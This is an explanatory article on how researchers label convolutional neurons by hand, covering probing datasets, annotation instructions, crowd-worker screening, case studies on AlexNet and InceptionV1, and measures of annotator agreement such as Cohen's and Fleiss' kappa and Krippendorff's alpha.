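# Labelling convolutional neurons by hand: methods, annotator agreement and pitfalls

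## What does a visual label on a convolutional neuron claim?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by passing them through layers of small pattern detectors learned from examples. Researchers call each detector a neuron or a unit. To find out what a neuron responds to, they often gather the pictures that activate it most strongly and describe what those pictures share in a word or short phrase, which becomes the neuron's label. Algorithms also produce labels, and these can differ from the ones people write for the same neuron.

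Human annotators labelled one neuron "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection, an algorithm that matches a neuron's responses against a large collection of annotated images, labelled it "crosswalk". The neuron is in the fourth convolutional layer of a copy of AlexNet, a 2012 network design, trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published both labels in *Network Dissection* and treated them as descriptions of one visual concept. That seems fair for the pictures shown, since a crosswalk seen from the kerb is a stack of horizontal white lines. But the labels imply different responses to other pictures. Window blinds should activate the neuron if "horizontal lines" is correct, but not if "crosswalk" is. The opposite is true of a crosswalk seen from the driver's seat, where the stripes run away from the camera.

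People can also name an object where the algorithm names a pattern. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that people called another neuron in the same layer a "windows" detector, while the algorithm matched it to the texture "chequered".

### From image to activation map

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned numbers. The network lays a filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each number in the filter by the input number beneath it, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole input. The filter's numbers stay the same throughout, so a filter that responds to a stripe in the top left corner responds to the same stripe at the bottom right. The first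 layer takes in the image and each later layer takes in the output of the layer before it, so a fourth-layer filter can combine edges and colours into something more complex.

The totals from one filter form a grid called an activation map, with high values wherever the image contains what the filter responds to. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines an AlexNet whose fourth layer has 384 filters, each producing a 13 by 13 map. One photograph therefore yields 169 numbers per filter and 64,896 for the layer.

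Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses the word only for a filter at a single position and calls the filter across all positions a channel. In labelling studies, "neuron" or "unit" usually means the whole channel, because the same filter is applied at every position. To rank images, these studies have to reduce the 169 values on the channel's map to one, and a common choice is the highest. A small patch of stripes in the corner of a street scene can then be enough to put the image near the top of the ranking.

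Each position on the map depends on a limited part of the image, its receptive field. The network's design sets the maximum size of this field, which for the fourth layer is a square 131 pixels on a side. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues also measured how much of that square affects the neuron's response. They took the images that excited a neuron most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a different 11-by-11-pixel patch hidden in every copy, and recorded how much the response changed. Averaged over images, the region that affected the response was about 60 pixels on a side, roughly a fifth of the maximum area. A region that small may contain a few white stripes but little of the road or the pedestrians that identify them as a crosswalk.

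### What annotators look at

Labelling starts with a probing dataset, the set of images that researchers run through the network to see when the neuron responds. The 2014 study of AlexNet used about 200,000 images, about half centred on objects and half showing scenes. Researchers then rank the images by how strongly they excite the neuron and take the highest-ranked few, called the top-activating images. Workers in that study saw 60 per neuron, about 0.03 per cent of the dataset.

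The pictures usually have the responding region marked. Bau and colleagues marked it by enlarging the coarse activation map to the size of the image and highlighting the places where the response passed a threshold, set so that only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset exceeded it. The highlight greatly narrows the annotator's choice of label, since an unmarked picture of a street could suggest a dozen.

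Feature visualisation generates an image instead of selecting existing ones. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would raise the neuron's response, alters the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural images. *Feature Visualization* argues that the method separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. If stripes alone are enough to activate the fourth-layer neuron, an optimised image need not include asphalt.

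One optimised image can mislead too. The same article shows a neuron in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, whose optimised image has eyes and downward curves. A viewer might well label it "top of a dog's head". When the researchers optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with a surface much like dog fur.

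Photographs also help people predict a neuron's response better than optimised images do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw either natural or optimised reference images for a neuron, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it strongly. With natural images they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, much more often than with optimised ones, and they were faster and more confident. The task required them only to judge resemblance, so the result doesn't show whether they could have labelled what they saw correctly.

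### Kinds of visual attribute

Labels range from simple visual properties to whole scenes. In the 2014 study, workers sorted their own labels into six groups: simple elements and colours (for example, "horizontal lines"), materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. Broden, the annotated image collection behind Network Dissection, uses a similar scale, and the table lists its vocabulary beside the neurons of the scene-trained AlexNet. The neuron counts cover only those whose written description other raters accepted as valid: 57 of 96 in layer 1, 258 of 384 in layer 4 and 194 of 256 in layer 5.

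| Attribute type | Example | Entries in Broden | Layer 1 neurons | Layer 4 neurons | Layer 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | blue | 11 | 36 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | chequered | 47 | 19 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | wood | 32 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | head | 234 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | car | 584 | 2 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | kitchen | 468 | 0 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures dominate the first layer, and objects dominate the fourth and fifth, but two first-layer neurons are labelled as object detectors. A first-layer neuron takes in a patch less than 20 pixels wide, which can hardly show an object, so those two labels probably describe the pictures better than what the neurons detect.

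The vocabulary also limits the possible labels. An annotator can write anything, whereas Network Dissection assigns the best match among 1,197 entries. Zhou and colleagues note that their algorithm could never find "the corner of a room", because Broden has no such entry. "Crosswalk" was the best available match, which does not show that the neuron detects crosswalks.

### Summary, response and role

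The disagreement over the AlexNet neuron is hard to settle partly because a label can be at least three different claims. It can be a summary of the images the annotator saw. It can be a claim about when the neuron responds strongly or weakly across all images, including those nobody looked at. Or it can be a claim about the neuron's role, meaning what the rest of the network uses its output for.

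Hand annotation is enough to produce a summary, which only requires people to look at the pictures and report what they have in common. Annotators are explicitly instructed to do this. Workers for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) had to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images". Bau, Zhou and colleagues gave raters 15 highlighted pictures and a phrase, and asked whether the phrase described most of them. Raters could correctly answer yes to both "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk" for the same pictures.

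A response claim needs pictures that researchers chose for some reason other than exciting the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why with an invented neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to the first three. Two quantities describe how well a label fits:

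- **Recall** is the share of the images exciting the neuron that show the labelled attribute. "Pet" and "animal" both score 3/3, and "dog" scores 2/3.
- **Precision** is the share of the images showing the attribute that excite the neuron. "Pet" scores 3/3 and "dog" 2/2, but "animal" drops to 3/6.

Raters who see only the images that excite a neuron can measure only a label's recall, so they can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the more accurate label. The same problem arises with the crosswalk example. If the neuron responds only to crosswalks, "horizontal lines" is too broad, but raters never see the blinds and ruled pages that fail to excite it. If the neuron responds to any horizontal stripes, "crosswalk" is too narrow, but raters can't detect this when the top images all happen to show crosswalks.

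Some labels survive the wider test. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a neuron that their algorithm had labelled "airplane", in a scene classifier trained without airplane labels. On a separate collection of object photographs, a cut-off on the neuron's peak response distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) got worse results when they re-examined neurons that Network Dissection had described as object detectors. These neurons missed many instances of their object and often responded when it was absent. Even a near-synonym of an accurate label can be inaccurate. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), the label "buffet"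 was confirmed for one neuron on new images, but only about 21 per cent of "sideboard" images activated it strongly.

Researchers can now test a label with pictures generated or edited for the purpose. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two candidate labels for one neuron from its top images. Both seemed reasonable summaries, so they had an image generator illustrate each. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, and pictures of "small round beards" at 0.26. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a similar score, based on the neuron's average response to generated pictures of the label. In *LINE* (2026), an image editor removes the labelled object from a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, and the researchers compare the neuron's response before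 and after.

Neither kind of test would settle the crosswalk case if researchers tested only the label "crosswalk". Generated crosswalks would also excite a stripe detector if the stripes had the right orientation, and erasing a crosswalk from a photograph also erases its stripes. More generally, Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images tend to favour labels that are too specific. To tell the two labels apart, researchers need images that fit only one of them, such as blinds, ruled paper, or a crosswalk rotated ninety degrees.

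Testing a role claim requires intervening on the network, because a neuron may respond to every crosswalk while later layers give its output almost no weight. One such intervention is ablation, which sets the neuron's output to zero to see what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ablated four of the 512 neurons in one layer, labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where chance is 50. This is good evidence that the four neurons matter for recognising ski resorts, but weaker evidence that their labels are right, because ablation removes a neuron's response to everything at once. If ablating the AlexNet neuron made the network worse at recognising streets, the result would be consistent with either of its proposed labels.

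### Why people label neurons

The most ambitious reason to label neurons is to audit a model. Zhou and colleagues explained individual classifications by multiplying each neuron's response by its classifier weight and listing the labels of the neurons that contributed most. For a photograph of gardening that the classifier had misclassified as "cutting vegetables", the list pointed to a neuron labelled "table" that had responded to the ground. Such an explanation depends on all three claims: the label fits the pictures it was based on, it also fits the new photograph, and the neuron influenced the decision.

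Labels can also help find networks that rely on irrelevant cues. If a neuron in a medical classifier responds to a hospital's stamp on the scan instead of the tissue, the images that activate it most may make this obvious. A label summarizing those images is a useful lead, but only further tests can show that the network depends on the stamp.

Hand-made labels also serve as reference data for automatic labelling. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* provides human descriptions of neurons in seven networks, with three annotators for each set of images, and scores automatic descriptions by their similarity to the human ones. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this presumes a single correct description for each neuron, and they doubt that many neurons have one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues even called the human labels for AlexNet "ground-truth interpretations". By that standard,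 "crosswalk" is wrong to the extent that it differs from the human label "horizontal lines", regardless of how the neuron responds to other horizontal lines, such as window blinds.

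## How do researchers label neurons by hand?

Human labels are useful as reference data only if another team could repeat the work and get similar labels. That depends a lot on what researchers do before annotation begins. They choose the neurons, a probing dataset and the images to show, mark the image regions that activate each neuron, write the instructions and screen the annotators. Afterwards, they usually merge the annotators' answers into a single label per neuron.

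### Choosing neurons and images

Researchers have to label a whole layer, or a random sample of it, to estimate how many of its neurons have a nameable theme. If they label only neurons that look interesting, they can show that such neurons exist but not how common they are. Labelling whole layers is a lot of work, though. The convolutional layers of AlexNet alone have 1,376 neurons.

Researchers can reduce the work by labelling only the activations that influenced particular decisions. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed annotators only the activations that together supplied 90 per cent of the positive evidence for a bird species. Researchers can also label neurons in groups. De Santis and Bianchi (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability*, grouped neurons whose activation maps highlighted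 the same region of a photograph. With three to eight groups per layer instead of hundreds of neurons, they could collect labels for nine layers and 50 photographs. But each group is specific to one photograph, so its label doesn't transfer to the neurons in it.

The probing dataset limits what annotators can see. The network's own training images are an obvious choice because they show how a neuron behaves on the kind of picture the network learned from. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, for this reason. Comparing networks with different training data requires a broader collection. Zhou and colleagues ran a mixture of object and scene pictures through two copies of AlexNet, one trained on objects and one on scenes. Of the 100 images that most strongly activated the last hidden layer, 78 came from the object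 collection for the object-trained network but only 24 for the scene-trained one, so object photographs alone would have left out most of the scene network's top images.

Researchers also have to decide how to rank the images. Instead of ranking by the highest value on the activation map, they can use the average, which favours images that contain the pattern throughout. For the neuron that people labelled "horizontal lines", the highest value might favour a street with a distant crosswalk, while the average might favour a wall of window blinds. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers rated labels from several automatic methods against ten images per neuron, ranked by average. The paper acknowledges that the right choice of images is unclear and that ranking by the highest value would probably have suited one of the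 competing methods better. The ranking rule may therefore affect which method is rated best.

The number of images per neuron ranges from ten in that experiment to 60 in the 2014 study. A larger set exposes exceptions but takes longer to label and tires people. Most studies show only the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Gorton instead divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each, so the set also included images with weak and moderate activations. Such a set is harder to summarise, but a label that fits it describes more of the neuron's behaviour.

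If researchers only highlight the responding region, annotators can still see the rest of the picture and may describe that instead. To prevent this, De Santis and Bianchi hid everything outside the region. But this also removes context, and a brown patch with no dog around it could be fur or carpet. As a compromise, they used an online guessing game in which players had to name the class of the photograph and say which features had helped them identify it. Players who were stuck could uncover more of the picture, up to five times, and the researchers took the visible share into account when they scored the labels. However, the game favours features that help a person guess, and De Santis and Bianchi note that the network may not use the same ones.

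### Writing the instructions

Annotators can write labels freely or judge labels from a list. Free text can reveal patterns that nobody anticipated, which is why Zhou and colleagues gave their workers no dictionary. But annotators may describe the same images as "stripes", "lines" and "horizontal edges", and someone then has to decide whether these are the same answer. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, but it may not include the right label. The workers in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* rated each label from 1 to 5 for how well it described most of the images, then picked the best. Low ratings could show that every label was poor, but the workers couldn't suggest a better one.

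Researchers can present neurons one at a time or side by side. Showing one at a time keeps each label independent of the others and makes it easy to divide the work among many people. But annotators can't compare neurons, so someone who writes "lines" for one can't know that the next responds to lines at a different angle. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues put all the highlighted regions for a bird species on one screen and let annotators group and name them freely. They cite earlier research in which people worked more efficiently and consistently when they saw many items together. But each name then depends on what else is on the screen.

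Instructions may also assume a single theme. Zhou and colleagues asked for one, whereas *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* told workers that the regions might show several different things, and one neuron received the label "plaid shirts and trees". A worker limited to one theme would have had to leave out the trees or use a label as broad as "patterns".

A single theme is more likely to fit when annotators see only the strongest responses. For *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), researchers judged by hand whether the concepts that an algorithm had assigned to each of 128 randomly chosen neurons were related. About 85 per cent of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts over the full range of activation, whereas an earlier study had found 31 per cent for the highest activations. Allowing several themes is also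 risky, because a long enough list can describe any set of pictures.

Annotators need a way to report that they see no pattern, because otherwise workers who want to be paid will write something anyway. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues let annotators leave items unnamed, and for most bird species roughly 20 to 40 per cent were. Some of these items looked like noise, such as a highlight along the edge of a picture. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar items to form a group. A blank answer is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no theme unless the annotator also gives a reason. It is also the quickest answer, so workers paid by the task have an incentive to choose it.

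### Screening annotators and merging their answers

Crowd studies often recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and filter workers by their record there. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* required an approval rate above 98 per cent and more than 10,000 approved tasks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* required only 95 per cent and 100 tasks, but added a test in which workers picked the best description for two neurons. Requiring a good record helps to keep out careless workers, while a test checks that people understand the task. Since researchers decide which answers are correct, a test may also favour people who describe pictures the way the researchers do.

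Workers for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* earned 8 cents per annotation, which took about 30 seconds. At that rate, the project's 60,000 annotations would have cost about $4,800 in pay and taken about 500 hours. Workers averaged only about two seconds for each of the 15 pictures in a set, including the time to write the sentence.

Merging the answers takes more judgement. De Santis and Bianchi collected 9,968 answers in Italian and English from 210 players. They split phrases into single words, removed words such as "the", translated the Italian and mapped synonyms to one term by hand, so that "column", "pilaster" and "pillar" all became "pillar". A person had to check the translations because some words depended on the picture. "Esso", for example, normally means "it" in Italian, but on a picture of a petrol pump it is the name of an oil company. This produced 12,082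 single-word labels, which they scored partly by how often players had given them. They then merged groups of neurons in the same layer that shared a top-scoring label, which reduced 1,954 groups to 1,192.

Splitting phrases into words makes answers countable but loses the relations between the words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Neither "grass" nor "animals" is an accurate label for it by itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing every annotator's full sentence, which also preserves disagreements. Anyone who needs one label per neuron still has to choose among the sentences, and a vote would tend to favour broad, familiar words over precise ones.

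### Crowd workers and the scene network

The 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues shows how these choices work together. They wanted to know whether a network trained only to recognise scenes also learns to detect objects, and they used the object-trained network for comparison. They expected annotators with no knowledge of the networks to be less biased. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw the 60 top-activating images for one neuron, cut down to the responding region, and completed three tasks:

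1. Write down the theme that the images share.
2. Mark the images that don't fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes.

The form also contained three images to which the neuron responded very negatively, and workers could not submit their answers until they had marked all three as misfits. This is a good check against careless clicking, because someone who rejected a quarter of the images at random would catch all three only about once in 64 attempts. It is a weaker check on the label, since a worker could reject three very different pictures and still write "crosswalk" for a neuron that responds to any horizontal stripes.

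The researchers then scored each neuron by the share of images that the worker had kept. They called this share precision, but it is the label's recall among the top images. A neuron entered the analysis of attribute types only if it scored above 75 per cent, which meant that the worker had rejected at most 14 of the 60 images. About 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer passed.

The score favours broad labels, because the same person wrote the label and decided which images fitted it. A worker who wrote "textures" could keep nearly everything, while one who wrote "chequered cloth" might reject 20 images and disqualify the neuron. The score also can't distinguish a neuron without a theme from one with two equally common themes, since either could score 50 per cent.

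Among the neurons that passed, the early layers of both networks had more detectors of simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more detectors of objects and scenes. The networks differed most in the later layers, where the scene-trained network had more object and scene detectors even though it was trained without object labels. The object-trained network had more detectors of simple elements, colours and object parts, and its part detectors were most common around the fourth layer.

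To count the objects, the researchers mapped the workers' labels by hand to the categories of SUN, a collection of scene photographs with every object marked. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, they counted 15 neurons for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The object-trained network had 15 neurons for dogs in the same layer, and several more for parts of dogs. Each lamp neuron responded to a different type of lamp, but the shared category "lamp" doesn't record those differences.

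The mapped labels also helped explain why the network has neurons for particular objects. The number of neurons for an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object occurs in SUN, but much more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This suggests that the network learns to detect the objects that help it tell scenes apart. An error in the hand mapping would have changed the neuron counts behind both correlations.

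Zhou and colleagues also report that 115 of the 256 neurons in that layer did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. The 2017 hand-labelling of the same layer, in a network of the same design, found 114 object detectors. It counted only labels that other raters had accepted, so the difference in procedure may explain the gap, although the two teams may also have used different copies of the network. Data on annotator agreement would help to explain the gap, but the 2014 paper gives neither an agreement figure nor the number of workers who labelled each neuron.

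### Researchers and InceptionV1

Researchers can also do the labelling themselves. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a taxonomy of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They sorted the neurons into families whose members detect similar things at different angles, scales or colours. *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that two simple families cover 85 per cent of the first layer, while the fifth layer has more than a dozen complex ones, including detectors for small heads and for circles.

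The first-layer families are colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular angle and spacing. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) counts 28 Gabor filters in that layer and lists one other group, "uncategorized", which presumably holds the remaining 15 per cent. For the second layer, it lists seven named families, such as "hatch" and "complex Gabor", and another uncategorised group.

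Olah's team had more evidence than a crowd worker gets. Besides the top images, they used feature visualisations and the weights that connect a neuron to the layers before and after it. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a neuron in a later layer whose top images show dogs' heads. The photographs would also fit a snout detector, or a detector for fur that occurs only on heads. But the feature visualisation combined a snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which favours the label "dog head". Researchers also have a more exact vocabulary. A crowd worker might write "lines" for both a Gabor filter and a complex Gabor detector, which responds to an edge whichever side is dark.

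The team could not sort every neuron. Olah put coverage at about 80 per cent in early vision. If coverage means the share of neurons placed in a named family, roughly 200 of the 1,056 early-vision neurons remained unsorted. Across the whole network, the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons "quite well".

The uncategorised group may include many neurons that have no single theme. Gorton re-examined one from the second layer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of simpler features. The neuron contributed to features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Placing it in any single family would have been misleading, so leaving it uncategorised was right. Gorton presents such cases as examples and did not test how common they are.

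Olah's team described the families as provisional. They suspected that some were real, but said many others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. They had studied some neurons in depth and others for only a few minutes. According to Dynamically Typed, they also thought the whole taxonomy might be useful to people but somewhat arbitrary. They reported no independent second sorting and no measure of agreement, so it is unclear whether other experts would have arrived at the same families.

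Dey and colleagues nevertheless used the taxonomy as a reference for judging automatic methods. They derived from it seven properties that they expected to matter in the first two layers, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and purple, and checked whether each method recovered them. The best method recovered all seven. But the researchers interpreted the output by eye, and they warn that people more readily notice a change they already have in mind, so the result only modestly supports the taxonomy.

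A single neuron can be labelled with a stricter procedure. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves of one orientation. They sampled images from every level of activation, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The four groups, each with a written definition, were curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. An opposing curve, for instance, had to differ from the expected orientation by more than 45 degrees. The groups separated clearly by activation, which is good evidence for the label at high activations.

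Cammarata already knew the proposed label, so the exercise tested that label rather than producing a new one. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Cammarata placed many images that excited the neuron outside both curve groups, but visualising what had caused the response revealed subtle curves in many of them. A second rater could have shown how often such errors occurred. Extending the procedure to all 1,056 early neurons would mean sorting about 845,000 images, and a second rater would double the number of judgements.

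### What a study must report

Even the exact copy of the network matters. Gorton found that a widely available version of InceptionV1, converted from one programming library to another, had small differences in one type of layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour. To make hand-made labels reproducible, a study should report:

- the exact network and layers, and how the researchers chose the neurons
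- the probing dataset, and whether the network trained on it
- the ranking rule, the number of images per neuron and the range of activations they cover
- the crop, the threshold for highlighting, and whether the rest of the picture stayed visible
- the full instructions, including any list of labels and whether annotators could give several themes or none
- who the annotators were, what they knew about the network, and how the researchers screened and paid them
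- the number of independent annotators per neuron, with all their original answers, including blanks
- the rules for merging answers, any cut-off, and how many neurons it excluded
- the agreement between annotators who worked separately, and how the researchers calculated it

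## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Agreement between annotators indicates whether another team would be likely to get similar labels. It measures reliability, the degree to which independent annotators give the same answer. It does not measure validity, the degree to which a label is true of the neuron. If the top-activating images of a stripe detector all happen to show crosswalks, ten careful annotators might all write "crosswalk" and be wrong about the neuron.

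Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares such annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists labelled images generated from a network. The paper treats their agreement as evidence that they interpreted the images consistently, not that the model is sound.

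High agreement is evidence of reliability only if the annotators worked separately, followed written instructions and could have been replaced by others. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, warns that recruiting close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result inflates agreement. Artstein and Poesio similarly warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research. If two members of Olah's team had sorted the InceptionV1 neurons separately, their agreement would have partly reflected a vocabulary they had developed together.

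### Percentages, kappas and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of neurons for which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because it depends on the number of possible answers. Two people who choose at random between "fits" and "does not fit" agree half the time, but only one time in six if they choose at random among six types of attribute.

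Most other measures correct for this with the same formula:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, both as proportions. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ mainly in how they estimate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who judge the same neurons using a fixed set of answers. It estimates chance from how often each annotator gives each answer:

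Aₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ

Here p₁ₖ is the share of neurons to which the first annotator gave answer k, and p₂ₖ is the second annotator's share.

Fleiss' kappa suits three or more annotators per neuron, who need not be the same people each time. This makes it useful for crowd studies. It counts agreeing pairs. If c annotators judge neuron i and nᵢₖ of them choose answer k, the agreement on that neuron is:

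Aᵢ = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

When two of three annotators accept a label and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement for that neuron, Aᵢ, is 1/3. The observed agreement, Aₒ, is the average of Aᵢ over all neurons. Chance agreement is Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all annotators' pooled answers that were k.

Fleiss' kappa pools the annotators' answers, so it fully penalises differences in strictness, while Cohen's kappa partly discounts them. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled measures for judging whether others could reproduce the labelling. They also note that Fleiss' kappa is not a true extension of Cohen's, despite the name, so studies that report "kappa" should specify which one they used.

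Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two answers for the same neuron, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two answers in the whole dataset. Researchers choose how to measure distance. For yes-or-no answers, the distance is 0 or 1, and alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For ratings from 1 to 5, it can be the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 have a distance of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a distance of 16. Researchers can also compute alpha when answers are missing, for instance when workers skip some neurons.

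Researchers who let annotators answer "uncertain" must decide how to count that answer. Gustav and colleagues calculated agreement both with "uncertain" as its own category and without it. Excluding "uncertain" answers can remove the hardest items. In one analysis, fewer than half of the images remained for Fleiss' kappa, and Gustav and colleagues advise caution about that figure.

### When one answer is very common

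Suppose two annotators judge whether proposed labels fit 100 neurons:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First annotator: no | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 labels, so Aₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say yes to 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the labels and no to 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, so Aₑ is about 0.781. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.31 and alpha is 0.32.

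Kappa is low here, even though the annotators agreed on 85 per cent of the labels, because high agreement is easy to reach when both accept nearly every label. If the first annotator had accepted every label without looking at the pictures, the two would have agreed on 87 labels, more than they actually did, and kappa would have been exactly 0. When annotators accept nearly every label, the evidence that they can tell good labels from bad comes mostly from the few they reject. In this example the first annotator rejected 12 labels, and the second rejected only five of those.

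If both annotators had said yes to 43 labels and no to 42, and disagreed on the other 15, agreement would still be 85 per cent, but kappa would be much higher, at 0.70, because their answers would be more balanced. A study that tests mostly good labels therefore tends to get a lower kappa than one that includes many bad ones, even if its annotators are equally careful.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Observed agreement was 84 per cent, but kappa was 0.04. They recommend a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which gave 0.88. AC1 uses the same basic formula but estimates chance agreement as Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible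 answers, this estimate shrinks as one becomes more common. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* gives a reason to want such a measure: if most cases really are positive, annotators may agree because they are right, but kappa treats that agreement as chance.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, because reliability requires the ability to distinguish between categories. The clinical trial data support them. One evaluator put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the other two put four and six in the rarer "community" category, so there is little evidence that the three could recognise a community trial. AC1 also gives an odd result in the neuron example. It is 0.81 for the two real annotators, but would be 0.85 if the first accepted everything without looking.

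Kappa is therefore the better measure of whether annotators can identify bad labels. The simple acceptance rates of 88 and 87 per cent are more useful for estimating how many labels people find acceptable. Readers can calculate either measure if a study publishes all four counts. When every answer is the same, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. This happened for five items in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, while another item had 97 per cent agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027.

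### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* compares this scale with a stricter one by McHugh. The 0.31 in the example is "fair" on the first scale and "minimal" on the second, and a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on the first and "moderate" on the second. If a study reports "moderate agreement" without the number or the scale, kappa could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.79.

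*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports McHugh's objection that 61 per cent agreement should not count as substantial, because it implies an error rate of about 40 per cent. That standard is reasonable for a clinical laboratory, but the objection confuses kappa with percentage agreement. If annotators use two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 80 per cent agreement.

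Landis and Koch described their cut-offs as arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. Researchers who analyse texts often use Krippendorff's thresholds instead. He accepted values above 0.8 as reliable and allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67, but later called even 0.8 a low standard. None of these thresholds accounts for how common each answer is, so the same annotators could pass with one set of neurons and fail with another.

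Landis and Koch's labels also don't show how uncertain the estimate of kappa is. With 100 neurons and only five joint rejections, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.58 for the example, which runs from "slight" to "moderate" on their scale.

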